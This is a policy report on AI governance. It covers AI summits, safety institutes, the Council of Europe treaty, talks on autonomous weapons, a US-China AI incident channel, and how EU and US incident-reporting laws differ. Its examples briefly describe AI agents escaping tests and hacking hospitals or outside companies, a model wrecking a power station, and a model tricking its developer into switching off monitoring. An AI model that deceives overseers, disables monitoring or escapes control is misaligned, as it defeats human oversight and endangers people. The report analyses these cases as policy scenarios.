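In November 2023 the British government brought 28 countries to Bletchley Park to discuss the risks of frontier AI. China attended, though some British politicians had objected to inviting it. In the final declaration, the governments recognised that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to cooperate on research but did not agree to any limits on the technology.

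| Summit | Who signed the main statement | United States | China | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | A shared warning, and support for a scientific report on risks |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign | A plan to define severe risks |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries | Did not sign | Signed | A statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI |
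| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organisations | Signed | Signed | Voluntary projects to spread AI's benefits |

The Seoul summit came closest to setting a common limit. Ministers agreed to work on thresholds at which a model's abilities would pose severe risks without safeguards, and to discuss proposals before the next summit, in Paris, but governments still had no common thresholds when that summit ended. Companies made a parallel promise in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and the frameworks they produced varied widely in quality.

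The summits' names changed along with the agenda, from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley to the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. In Paris the American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Neither America nor Britain signed the Paris statement, but their reasons differed. Britain wanted more clarity on global governance and more attention to national security. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity.

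The change of government in Washington partly explains this shift. France and India, which chaired the Paris summit together, both wanted to attract investment and build up their own AI industries. As more countries joined, the summits also had to interest governments that worried less about losing control of a frontier model than about having no access to one. By Barrett's three-part test, the New Delhi declaration did well on participation, with both superpowers and the most signatures of the four, but it required no substantial change in behaviour. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the New Delhi summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

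The summits' most lasting result is probably the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned at Bletchley. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, led the experts who wrote it, and full editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026. It gives governments a common account of the evidence but, by design, makes no policy recommendations.

### What became of the safety institutes

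Britain and the United States announced national AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit. The institutes test models and study how to test them better. In November 2024 nine countries and the EU, but not China, launched an international network of such bodies in San Francisco. The United States chaired the network, and the other countries were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea.

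Both leading institutes soon dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, with more emphasis on crime and national security. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. In December 2025 the network also changed its name, to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over its coordination.

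The technical work continued after the names changed. In joint exercises, members ran the same tests on the same models and compared the results. In one exercise covering ten languages, they found that safeguards were somewhat weaker in most languages other than English. This work matters because two laboratories can get different results from the same model if they give it different instructions or allow it a different number of attempts. If a treaty ever limited what a model may do, its members would need to agree on how to measure compliance.

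Measurement is also the easiest part of AI safety for governments to cooperate on, because a common test does not oblige anyone to act on a bad result. The network cannot require a company to hand over a model, and no member has to stop a release because another member's institute found a danger. Drug regulators have a similar arrangement in the ICH, where they agreed on how to test medicines but still decide separately which ones to approve. Unlike the AI institutes, however, they can keep a product off the market by refusing to approve it.

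### The Council of Europe convention

The first binding international treaty on AI opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Council of Europe, which also produced the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, negotiated it with the EU and 11 non-member countries. The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU were among the first to sign, and Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed in 2025.

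The treaty requires members to ensure that AI is used consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Suppose a city uses AI to decide who receives housing benefit. A member state would have to ensure that the city documents the system, that rejected applicants can learn enough to contest the decision, and that an authority can hear their complaints. It would also have to assess the system's risks and consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, though the treaty does not name any use that countries must ban.

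The main dispute in the negotiations was how the treaty should apply to private companies. The United States and several other countries did not want it to bind companies automatically, while the EU wanted wide coverage. Under the compromise, the duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies working for them. For other companies, each member declares whether it will apply the treaty's duties or address the risks through "other appropriate measures". If a bank used AI to refuse mortgages, one member could apply the treaty's duties to the bank, while another could rely on its existing consumer law.

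Members also need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, though those activities must still respect international law. The treaty excludes national defence altogether. It also excludes most research and development on systems not yet in use, so it would hardly affect a company training a frontier model.

The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it. The EU would count towards the five but not the three. The convention had not taken effect by the end of 2025. The United States looks unlikely to ratify it while the administration rejects global governance of AI. Even in force, the treaty would change little within the EU, which plans to implement it mainly through its own AI Act.

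The Council of Europe's AI convention has no inspectors. Members would report to a conference of the parties, which could discuss problems and recommend amendments. It is a framework convention, like the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which also looked weak until governments added the Montreal Protocol two years later. But Vienna's members were already negotiating limits on particular chemicals, whereas no comparable protocol on frontier AI was under negotiation when the Council of Europe's treaty opened for signature.

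### The UN panel and the Geneva dialogue

At the UN, the United States has moved from leading work on AI to opposing much of it. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI without a vote. In August 2025 the Assembly created a scientific panel and an annual dialogue, both limited to non-military AI. When it appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

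The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first findings, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026. Its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. The panel also describes a version of Collingridge's dilemma, in which governments that wait for conclusive evidence may miss their chance to prevent harm. The findings cover seven areas, including economic effects, security and child safety.

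The report was meant to give governments a common starting point for the first dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes the meeting as a platform where all governments, along with companies, academics and campaigners, can discuss cooperation and share lessons. Diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia chaired it. The agenda included safety, as well as computing power, skills and open models for developing countries. Many of these countries do not belong to the G7 or the OECD, so the UN process gives them more representation.

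However, the UN dialogue that the AI panel informs cannot adopt binding rules. The ozone treaties also relied on expert panels, but member countries could respond to those panels' findings by voting to tighten the limits on a chemical. The AI panel's next annual report is due before the second dialogue, in New York in May 2027, and frontier models will have improved a great deal by then. The panel plans shorter briefs on fast-moving issues in the meantime.

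### China's proposed organisation

China wants international bodies to have a larger role in governing AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and China suggested basing it in Shanghai. The accompanying action plan called for common standards, safety work, and help for developing countries with computing power, data and training. President Xi promoted the idea at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea that November.

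The offer appeals to governments that cannot afford to build their own models, and Chinese companies lead in models that anyone can download. The offer also serves China's interests, since the host of a new organisation has some influence over its staff, agenda and technical standards. The organisation China proposed is for cooperation and would have no inspectors who could examine Chinese laboratories.

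The United States is very unlikely to join the organisation. When Asia-Pacific leaders met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Xi called for cooperation on safety while Trump opposed global regulation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). An organisation without the United States could still help its members use AI and agree on standards, but it would have no authority over most frontier AI companies. Aviation had a similar split between the Paris and Havana conventions until the Chicago Convention replaced both.

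### Autonomous weapons after the November conference

Governments discuss military AI in separate talks. Since 2014 they have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members banned blinding lasers by adding a protocol in 1995. An expert group had until the end of 2026 to work out elements of a possible agreement, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, wanted negotiations on binding rules to begin by then.

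Before the convention's review conference that November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting such negotiations. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. That figure includes countries that were merely open to negotiating, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

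The convention's 128 members decide by consensus. Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and later rejected the word "negotiate" in the final report. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. The United States preferred voluntary norms to new prohibitions. If the convention could decide by a two-thirds vote, as members of the Montreal Protocol can, 86 votes would have been enough.

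On 21 November the conference gave the expert group two more years to "elaborate" an instrument. Members will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross committee that had campaigned against blinding lasers, regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate" mandate to negotiate binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement but conceded that the glass might be half empty. The group can now draft an instrument, but it is unclear whether Russia, which refused to negotiate a binding text in 2026, will accept one in 2028.

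Armies would give up much more under a ban on autonomous weapons than they did under the ban on blinding lasers. Autonomous weapons could give them a clear advantage, because a drone that can choose its own target keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link. Activists say that armed forces have already used such drones in a few conflicts. A ban would also be hard to verify. The same drone might need a human's approval in one mode and not in another, and its owner could change the software after an inspector had left.

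Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate one outside the convention under majority voting rules, as governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States and Russia joined neither of those treaties. An autonomous weapons treaty without the two countries might still discourage others from buying such weapons, but it would not bind two of the main developers.

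### The US-China channel for AI incidents

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement covered a narrow but very dangerous use of AI, and neither side offered a way to verify compliance.

The United States and China discussed AI again during trade talks in September 2026, two months after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked outside companies. Xinhua, China's state news agency, called the exchanges candid and constructive in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). American officials announced plans for an incident line before Trump and Xi met in Washington, but the leaders ended their meeting without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first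 AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

On 26 September China and the US confirmed the channel in separate statements. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits in November and to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The White House said the next high-level exchange would take place "by November" (*US, China agree on AI incident channel*, 2026). According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House also said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence.

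In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the planned US-China channel would carry rapid warnings about serious AI incidents. He said the dialogue between the two countries would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep humans in control of them (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later, the public still did not know what would trigger a warning, who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

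These details would matter if, for example, AI agents escaped from a test at an American company and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers. The company would probably know first, so it would need a reason to tell the US government quickly. An American official would then have to decide whether a break-in at one hospital was serious enough to report to China. If the message reached Beijing at night, someone there would need the authority to act on it, and would want to know which systems to disconnect and whether the agents were still running.

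A prompt warning could stop China from mistaking the accident for an attack, which would benefit both countries. The 1963 hotline had the same appeal. But a warning would also reveal a failure at an American company and perhaps something about what its unreleased models can do. Either government might keep quiet about incidents it thought the other would not notice. Hiding a nuclear accident is less tempting when radiation crosses a border, because other countries can detect it. An AI incident can stay inside one company's computers, and even when it spreads, the victim may not be able to tell whose model was responsible.

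On 17 November, the dialogue planned for that month was still described as "due", and neither government is known to have since announced that it took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to draw up an action plan for relations between the two countries, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). A meeting between leaders is a poor substitute for the planned dialogue, because specialists have to settle matters such as alert thresholds. Kelly and her co-authors argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis.

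### The promise on military decisions

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced on television that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. This goes well beyond the nuclear promise of 2024, but its scope is unclear. In a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent first applies the rule to "any military decisions" and then only to "major" operations. Under the narrower version, a drone could attack a single vehicle on its own if a human had approved the wider campaign.

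"Involved" is also a weak word. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of 50 targets is involved, but has only a fifth of a second for each and cannot really judge any of them. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how human control would work in practice.

Bessent described the agreement on the same day that American diplomats in Geneva were resisting a mandate to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons. The two positions are compatible because each army can interpret a spoken promise between two leaders for itself, while a treaty would define the forbidden weapons and give other countries grounds for complaint. The promise may still be useful if it leads military officials to discuss which decisions they would never leave to a machine. Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect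 the agreement. That same week, his government tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

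## Differing AI laws in Europe, the United States and Asia

Governments have no binding agreement on frontier AI, so a company that sells one model worldwide has to follow the law of each place. The EU has one broad law, China has a separate rule for each kind of service, and Japan relies mostly on encouragement. The United States has no federal law on frontier models. Three states have passed nearly identical laws, and Congress has argued since 2025 over whether to override them. Complying with all these laws probably costs a large developer little, and a bigger problem is that some developers fall outside most of them.

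### How the main laws differ

| Place | Approach | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| EU | One law, with stricter duties for riskier AI | Bans since February 2025; general-purpose models since August 2025; high-risk uses from December 2027 |
| China | Separate rules for each kind of service | Generative services since August 2023; labels since September 2025 |
| South Korea | One law that supports the industry and sets some safety duties | Since January 2026 |
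| Japan | Promotion of AI, with no fines | Since September 2025 |
| US states | Safety laws for frontier developers, among many narrower laws | California since January 2026; New York and Illinois from January 2027 |

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans a few practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour. Companies must document their general-purpose models, and makers of the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission could enforce these duties only from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary way to meet the safety duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

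The Act's longest list of duties covers "high-risk" uses, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. These duties were supposed to take effect in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed were late. In May 2026 negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to postpone the duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys. The delay hardly affects frontier developers, whose duties had already begun. The negotiators also agreed to ban AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent.

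China holds companies responsible for what their public AI services produce, and that content must respect "core socialist values". Under a national testing standard for this rule, a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a set of acceptable ones. AI-made images, sound and video need a label that people can notice and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Social media platforms have to look for the hidden label. If they find none but detect other traces of AI, they mark the post as suspected AI content.

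South Korea's law requires developers of the largest models to manage risks throughout a model's life. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Under Japan's law, companies are expected to cooperate with the government, which can investigate harmful uses and give advice.

California passed the first American law on frontier AI safety, SB 53, in September 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts that the governor had vetoed a stricter bill the year before. New York then rewrote its RAISE Act to match SB 53, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two laws require identical safety frameworks. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. All three laws require large developers to publish a safety framework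 and follow it. This makes what were voluntary commitments legally binding, although each company still chooses its own risk thresholds. Only Illinois requires independent audits, starting in 2028.

### One incident under four sets of rules

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 an American company learns that a model has escaped its control. The model has permanently wrecked the control system of a Spanish power station and injured two workers. The company has revenue of $20 billion a year and offers the model in all three states and the EU. Training the model took more than 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold in the American laws.

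| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must report** | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ calculations | Same | Same | Makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ calculations |
| **What counts** | Stolen or altered weights, or loss of control, if someone is hurt; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises such a risk | Same | Same | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights law; under the code, also serious cybersecurity breaches |
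| **Usual deadline** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| **Imminent danger to life** | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| **Who receives the report** | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | The Commission's AI Office |
| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

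The three states define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use almost the same words throughout.

The European report would be due first, on Wednesday. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The New York and Illinois reports would be due by 9 a.m. on Thursday, and California's by 16 March. If the model were still out of the company's control and might kill someone, the company would have to warn an authority by Tuesday morning. The state laws let it choose any suitable police or safety agency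 with jurisdiction, so a single warning might satisfy all three.

The company could use one document as its first report everywhere. New York and Illinois require the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short description. California's requirements are similar, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The EU's code also calls for the chain of events and the company's response, followed by updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The company could write the European report by Wednesday and shorten it for the states, but it would have to send reports to five offices.

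No state accepts a report made to another state or to the EU. Each has a procedure for accepting compliance with an equivalent federal rule, but Congress has not passed one. New York would still require a copy of any federal report. Illinois would accept a federal rule only if the rule also required independent audits at least as strict as the state's own, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes.

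### Incidents that only some of the laws cover

Differing definitions of a reportable incident cause more trouble than differing forms, because the same incident may have to be reported in Europe but not in the United States, or the reverse.

| Incident | The three states | EU |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights and nobody is hurt | No report | Report within 5 days |
| A model tricks its developer into switching off monitoring, which raises a catastrophic risk but does no harm | Report | Probably no report |
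| A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ calculations causes a death | No report | Report within 10 days |

The American gap on stolen weights is hard to justify. A thief can remove the model's safeguards, and by the time anyone is hurt it may be too late to get the weights back. A federal bill would apparently close this gap. Its definition of an incident includes theft of weights without mentioning injury, according to a July summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of the bill's sponsors. The European gap matters too, because a model's deception of its developer could be an early warning of a much worse incident.

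The break-ins by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 are not known to have injured anyone. California's law would require OpenAI to report them only if they caused catastrophic harm, or if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The EU's code lists cyberattacks among the breaches that companies must report within five days.

The fines also differ greatly. If the company in the example reported to nobody, the EU could fine it up to $600 million, while the three states together could fine it $3 million for a first violation. The states can fine only developers with revenue above $500 million, so a smaller frontier developer must report incidents but faces no fine under these laws for failing to do so.

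Regulators have tried to make reporting incidents less risky for companies. New York and Illinois exempt incident reports from their public records laws. In Europe, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* questions whether this will hold in practice. California and Illinois also protect employees who reveal an incident that their company has hidden, but New York's act has no such provision.

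### The dispute over preemption

Republicans in Congress first tried to override state AI laws in 2025 with a ten-year ban on state regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove it from a budget bill. Quinlan (2025) reports in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that they tried again in November.

President Trump then acted without Congress, ordering the Justice Department on 11 December 2025 to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that a president cannot cancel state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed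 a statement that federal law already overrides state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission had no power to override state law either.

The courts have not settled the question. In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law on AI that makes important decisions about people. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it, but in May 2026, before any court ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker law based on giving people notice. The lawsuits may have contributed to the change, although the governor had criticised the original law from the day he signed it.

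In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft defined development as everything a developer does before deployment. States could still have regulated how people use AI. For example, a state could have restricted the use of a chatbot in schools, but could not have required its maker to test it for biological dangers before release.

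The draft would have replaced the three frontier laws with similar federal duties, including audits. It would have allowed fines of up to $1 million a day, a stronger penalty for large developers than under state law. But if Congress had overlooked a danger in how companies build models, no state could have responded during those three years.

On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from adding new duties for AI developers on transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

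In the November 2026 midterms, Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027 (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). On 19 November Trahan published a new outline of the FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. The full text had not appeared by the end of the month. If Congress passed the bill, President Trump could veto it, and overriding him would require a two-thirds vote in each chamber. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) hopes that the threat of a veto will lead to a light-touch law. The threat could also result in no federal law, which would leave regulation to the states.

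### The cases for one federal rule and for state laws

The tech industry's best-known argument for preempting state AI laws is an estimate of how much it would save the federal government. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) puts the savings at about $600 billion through 2035. Of that, $561 billion is extra tax revenue the association expects from faster adoption of AI. If preemption did not speed up adoption, only about $39 billion would remain. The association also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, but only 131 became law, and the count is a poor guide to how many apply to any one company.

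A better argument for a federal rule, which needs no such estimate, is that a stolen model could harm people in every state and the federal government has intelligence agencies that can help assess the danger. It can also afford more specialists. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had $15 million. Uniform rules matter more for audits than for incident reports. Sending one report to several offices takes little work, but if ten states each required an audit to a different standard, companies and the few qualified auditors would waste a lot of time.

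The main argument for state action is that Congress has no general law on frontier AI, just as it has none on privacy, to replace the state laws it might displace. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the current floor on state legislation into "a federal ceiling". States can also test ideas before Congress adopts them. Illinois passed an audit requirement that California and New York lacked, and the federal bill would also require audits.

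State laws have also varied less than the word "patchwork" suggests. By the formula for overlapping rules, another state's law adds little cost if it is nearly identical to existing ones. This could change if more states passed laws and stopped copying one another.

A federal floor would let states set stricter rules, so it would not guarantee uniformity. If Congress required incident reports within 72 hours, that limit would replace California's 15-day limit, but a state with a 24-hour limit could keep it. Some rules would be harder to compare. If a state required reports within 24 hours but only for deaths, a court would have to decide whether that was stricter than a 72-hour rule that also covered injuries. Congress could reduce duplicate reporting by creating one federal form and letting states receive copies, even if states kept different rules on other matters. For frontier developers,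 that seems better than a freeze, because models change a great deal in three years.

### Delayed products, costs and common standards

Several AI products have reached Europe later than the United States. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the United States in March 2023 and in the EU that July, after talks with the Irish privacy regulator. Apple's AI features reached American iPhones in October 2024 and European ones about five months later. Meta's assistant arrived in Europe about a year and a half after its American launch. Meta also excluded companies based in the EU from its licence for some models that interpret images.

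These delays are evidence that rules affect what people can buy, but only weak evidence of the AI Act's effects. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025, after all of these launches. Apple blamed EU competition law for its delay, and Meta's dispute was mainly about using Europeans' personal data for training. Waiting also had some benefits, since Google added privacy controls before it launched Bard in Europe.

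Estimates of the Act's cost are mostly forecasts. In its 2021 proposal, the European Commission put the cost of the high-risk rules at €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking that it complied. Together, these costs equal 5 to 9% of the system's value. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank linked to ITIF, estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers whose work it had used objected that many companies already did much of what the law required. Because the high-risk rules have been postponed, nobody can yet check either forecast against actual costs.

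Frontier developers seem to follow one standard across the United States. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine call the three state laws a de facto national standard, because developers offer the same models everywhere. This resembles the Brussels effect, since training a separate model for each state would be far too expensive. But the laws are only part of the reason. New York's legislature acknowledged in its act that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily.

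It costs companies much less to vary a product between countries than to vary the model behind it. They can switch off a feature in Europe or add a label in China without retraining the model. Safety measures built into a model during training are therefore likely to spread across borders, while companies are more likely to follow rules about labels, complaints and personal data only where those rules apply.

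### Developers that the laws miss

These laws can apply to developers with head offices abroad. New York's act covers any frontier model that someone develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state, and the EU's covers models that companies place on its market. But fines can be hard to collect, because a foreign company with no office, bank account or paying customers in New York has little to lose by ignoring the state's attorney general, especially if people can download its model for free.

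A company could also build a powerful model in a lightly regulated country and use it only for its own research. The EU's duties depend mainly on whether a model reaches the European market. China's generative AI rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so they largely exempt internal research and products sold only abroad. The three state laws do cover risks from internal use, but only for models with some connection to those states. If such a model escaped the company's control, it could do damage in countries whose regulators did not know it existed.

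The thresholds also miss capable models trained with less computing power. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which matched some leading American models in late 2024, with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power, so a fixed threshold will miss more capable models each year unless lawmakers lower it or measure what a model can do. The EU can already apply the same rules to a model below its threshold if its abilities are comparable to those of models above it. *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need another law.

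## Which lessons from earlier technologies carry over to AI

National laws do not cover some AI developers, which is one reason researchers keep proposing a treaty on AI, usually based on an earlier one. The most popular precedent is nuclear inspection. Inspection suits the chips and data centres that frontier AI needs, but it works poorly once a model has been built, because anyone who obtains the model's files can copy them. Studies of past treaties suggest that penalties matter more than monitoring alone, though the evidence is weaker than their bleak main conclusion implies.

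### What 224 studies of treaties found

In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, the first attempt to pool measurements of what treaties achieve across many fields. Hoffman wrote for Democracy Without Borders that they searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects. A co-author explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only about 82 of those studies gave enough detail for the team to combine their results. The analysis covered 53 of the more than 250,000 treaties that exist.

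The studies measured outcomes as different as child labour and trade, so the team converted each result to a z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. This puts everything on one scale but mixes the size of an effect with the precision of the study. A treaty that cuts pollution by 10%, with a standard error of 5 points, would score 2. One that cuts it by 2%, with a standard error of 0.5 points, would score 4, although its effect is only a fifth as large. The pooled scores are therefore a better guide to whether treaties have any effect than to how much they achieve.

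In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman found that only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their aims. They found no measurable benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, shipping or security. Treaties in these fields did better if they provided for enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, but complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Treaties negotiated by fewer countries also seemed to do better.

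The team planned its comparisons of fields and enforcement mechanisms in advance, in a published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*. Trade treaties worked with or without formal enforcement, probably because a country can close its market to another that breaks its promises.

The main objection to such studies is that countries choose which treaties to join. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein, 2005) asked whether countries comply because a treaty binds them or because of the conditions that led them to sign. It used an International Monetary Fund rule as its example, so the doubt extends to finance treaties. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) replied that a treaty can both attract willing countries and change their behaviour.

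Selection can make treaties look harmful too. Countries that sign human rights treaties tend to commit more abuses, and the political scientist Yonatan Lupu argues that this probably reflects which countries sign, as Washington Monthly reports. Selection may also explain one of Hoffman's results, which linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to more child labour.

The enforcement result has a similar weakness, since governments may accept penalties mainly when they already expect to comply. The finding that effects were largest when researchers measured them at signing also has this weakness. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that the negotiations themselves change behaviour, but the same pattern would appear if governments signed when they were already about to change.

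A lack of measurable benefit also doesn't prove that a treaty failed. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many treaties have had too little study, and an average for a whole field can hide a success like the Montreal Protocol. The review left out treaties between two countries, so it offers no direct evidence on the US-Russian missile limits, which are among the closest precedents for a deal between the United States and China.

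Hoffman's team found no benefit from oversight or transparency alone, which challenges a common assumption in AI governance. Wasil and colleagues, for instance, put verification first among their lessons from five security agreements. Both can be right if inspections work only when a country that fails them faces consequences. The chemical industry's audits had little effect because they lacked such consequences, while a bad inspection could shut an American nuclear plant.

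### How scholars compare earlier cases

Other researchers ask which past problem AI most resembles. Greenspon compared eleven arrangements on four attributes: how involved companies and other private groups are, how hard the field is to enter, how much national security is at stake, and how well a country or company can do by staying out.

AI looks difficult on three of these, because private companies lead the field, governments consider it vital to security, and countries outside the existing agreements lose almost nothing. In 2020, Greenspon also considered AI easy to enter, because software was free and hardware was getting cheaper. That is still true of using AI, but only a few companies can now afford to train a frontier model, which makes the number of parties to a deal more manageable.

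Greenspon then sets out three trade-offs. One comes from the economist Dani Rodrik, who argued that countries can fully have only two of three things: close integration, national sovereignty and policies accountable to voters. If every country wrote its own rules for facial recognition, a Korean company might have to adapt its product separately for Sweden and Brazil. A common rule would avoid this but take the decision away from national governments. Countries could keep both integration and sovereignty by hardly regulating, even if voters wanted protection.

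The other trade-offs concern negotiation. Strict rules attract fewer members, and delegates who answer closely to voters at home find it harder to compromise. Greenspon suggests giving delegates to an AI body long, fixed terms. That would free them from daily politics but could make the body seem remote, which matters if it restricts a technology that many people use.

Vermeer matches kinds of AI to earlier technologies:

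| Kind of AI | Closest model |
|---|---|
| Could cause serious and widespread harm, is expensive to build, and needs physical equipment that others can monitor | Nuclear technology |
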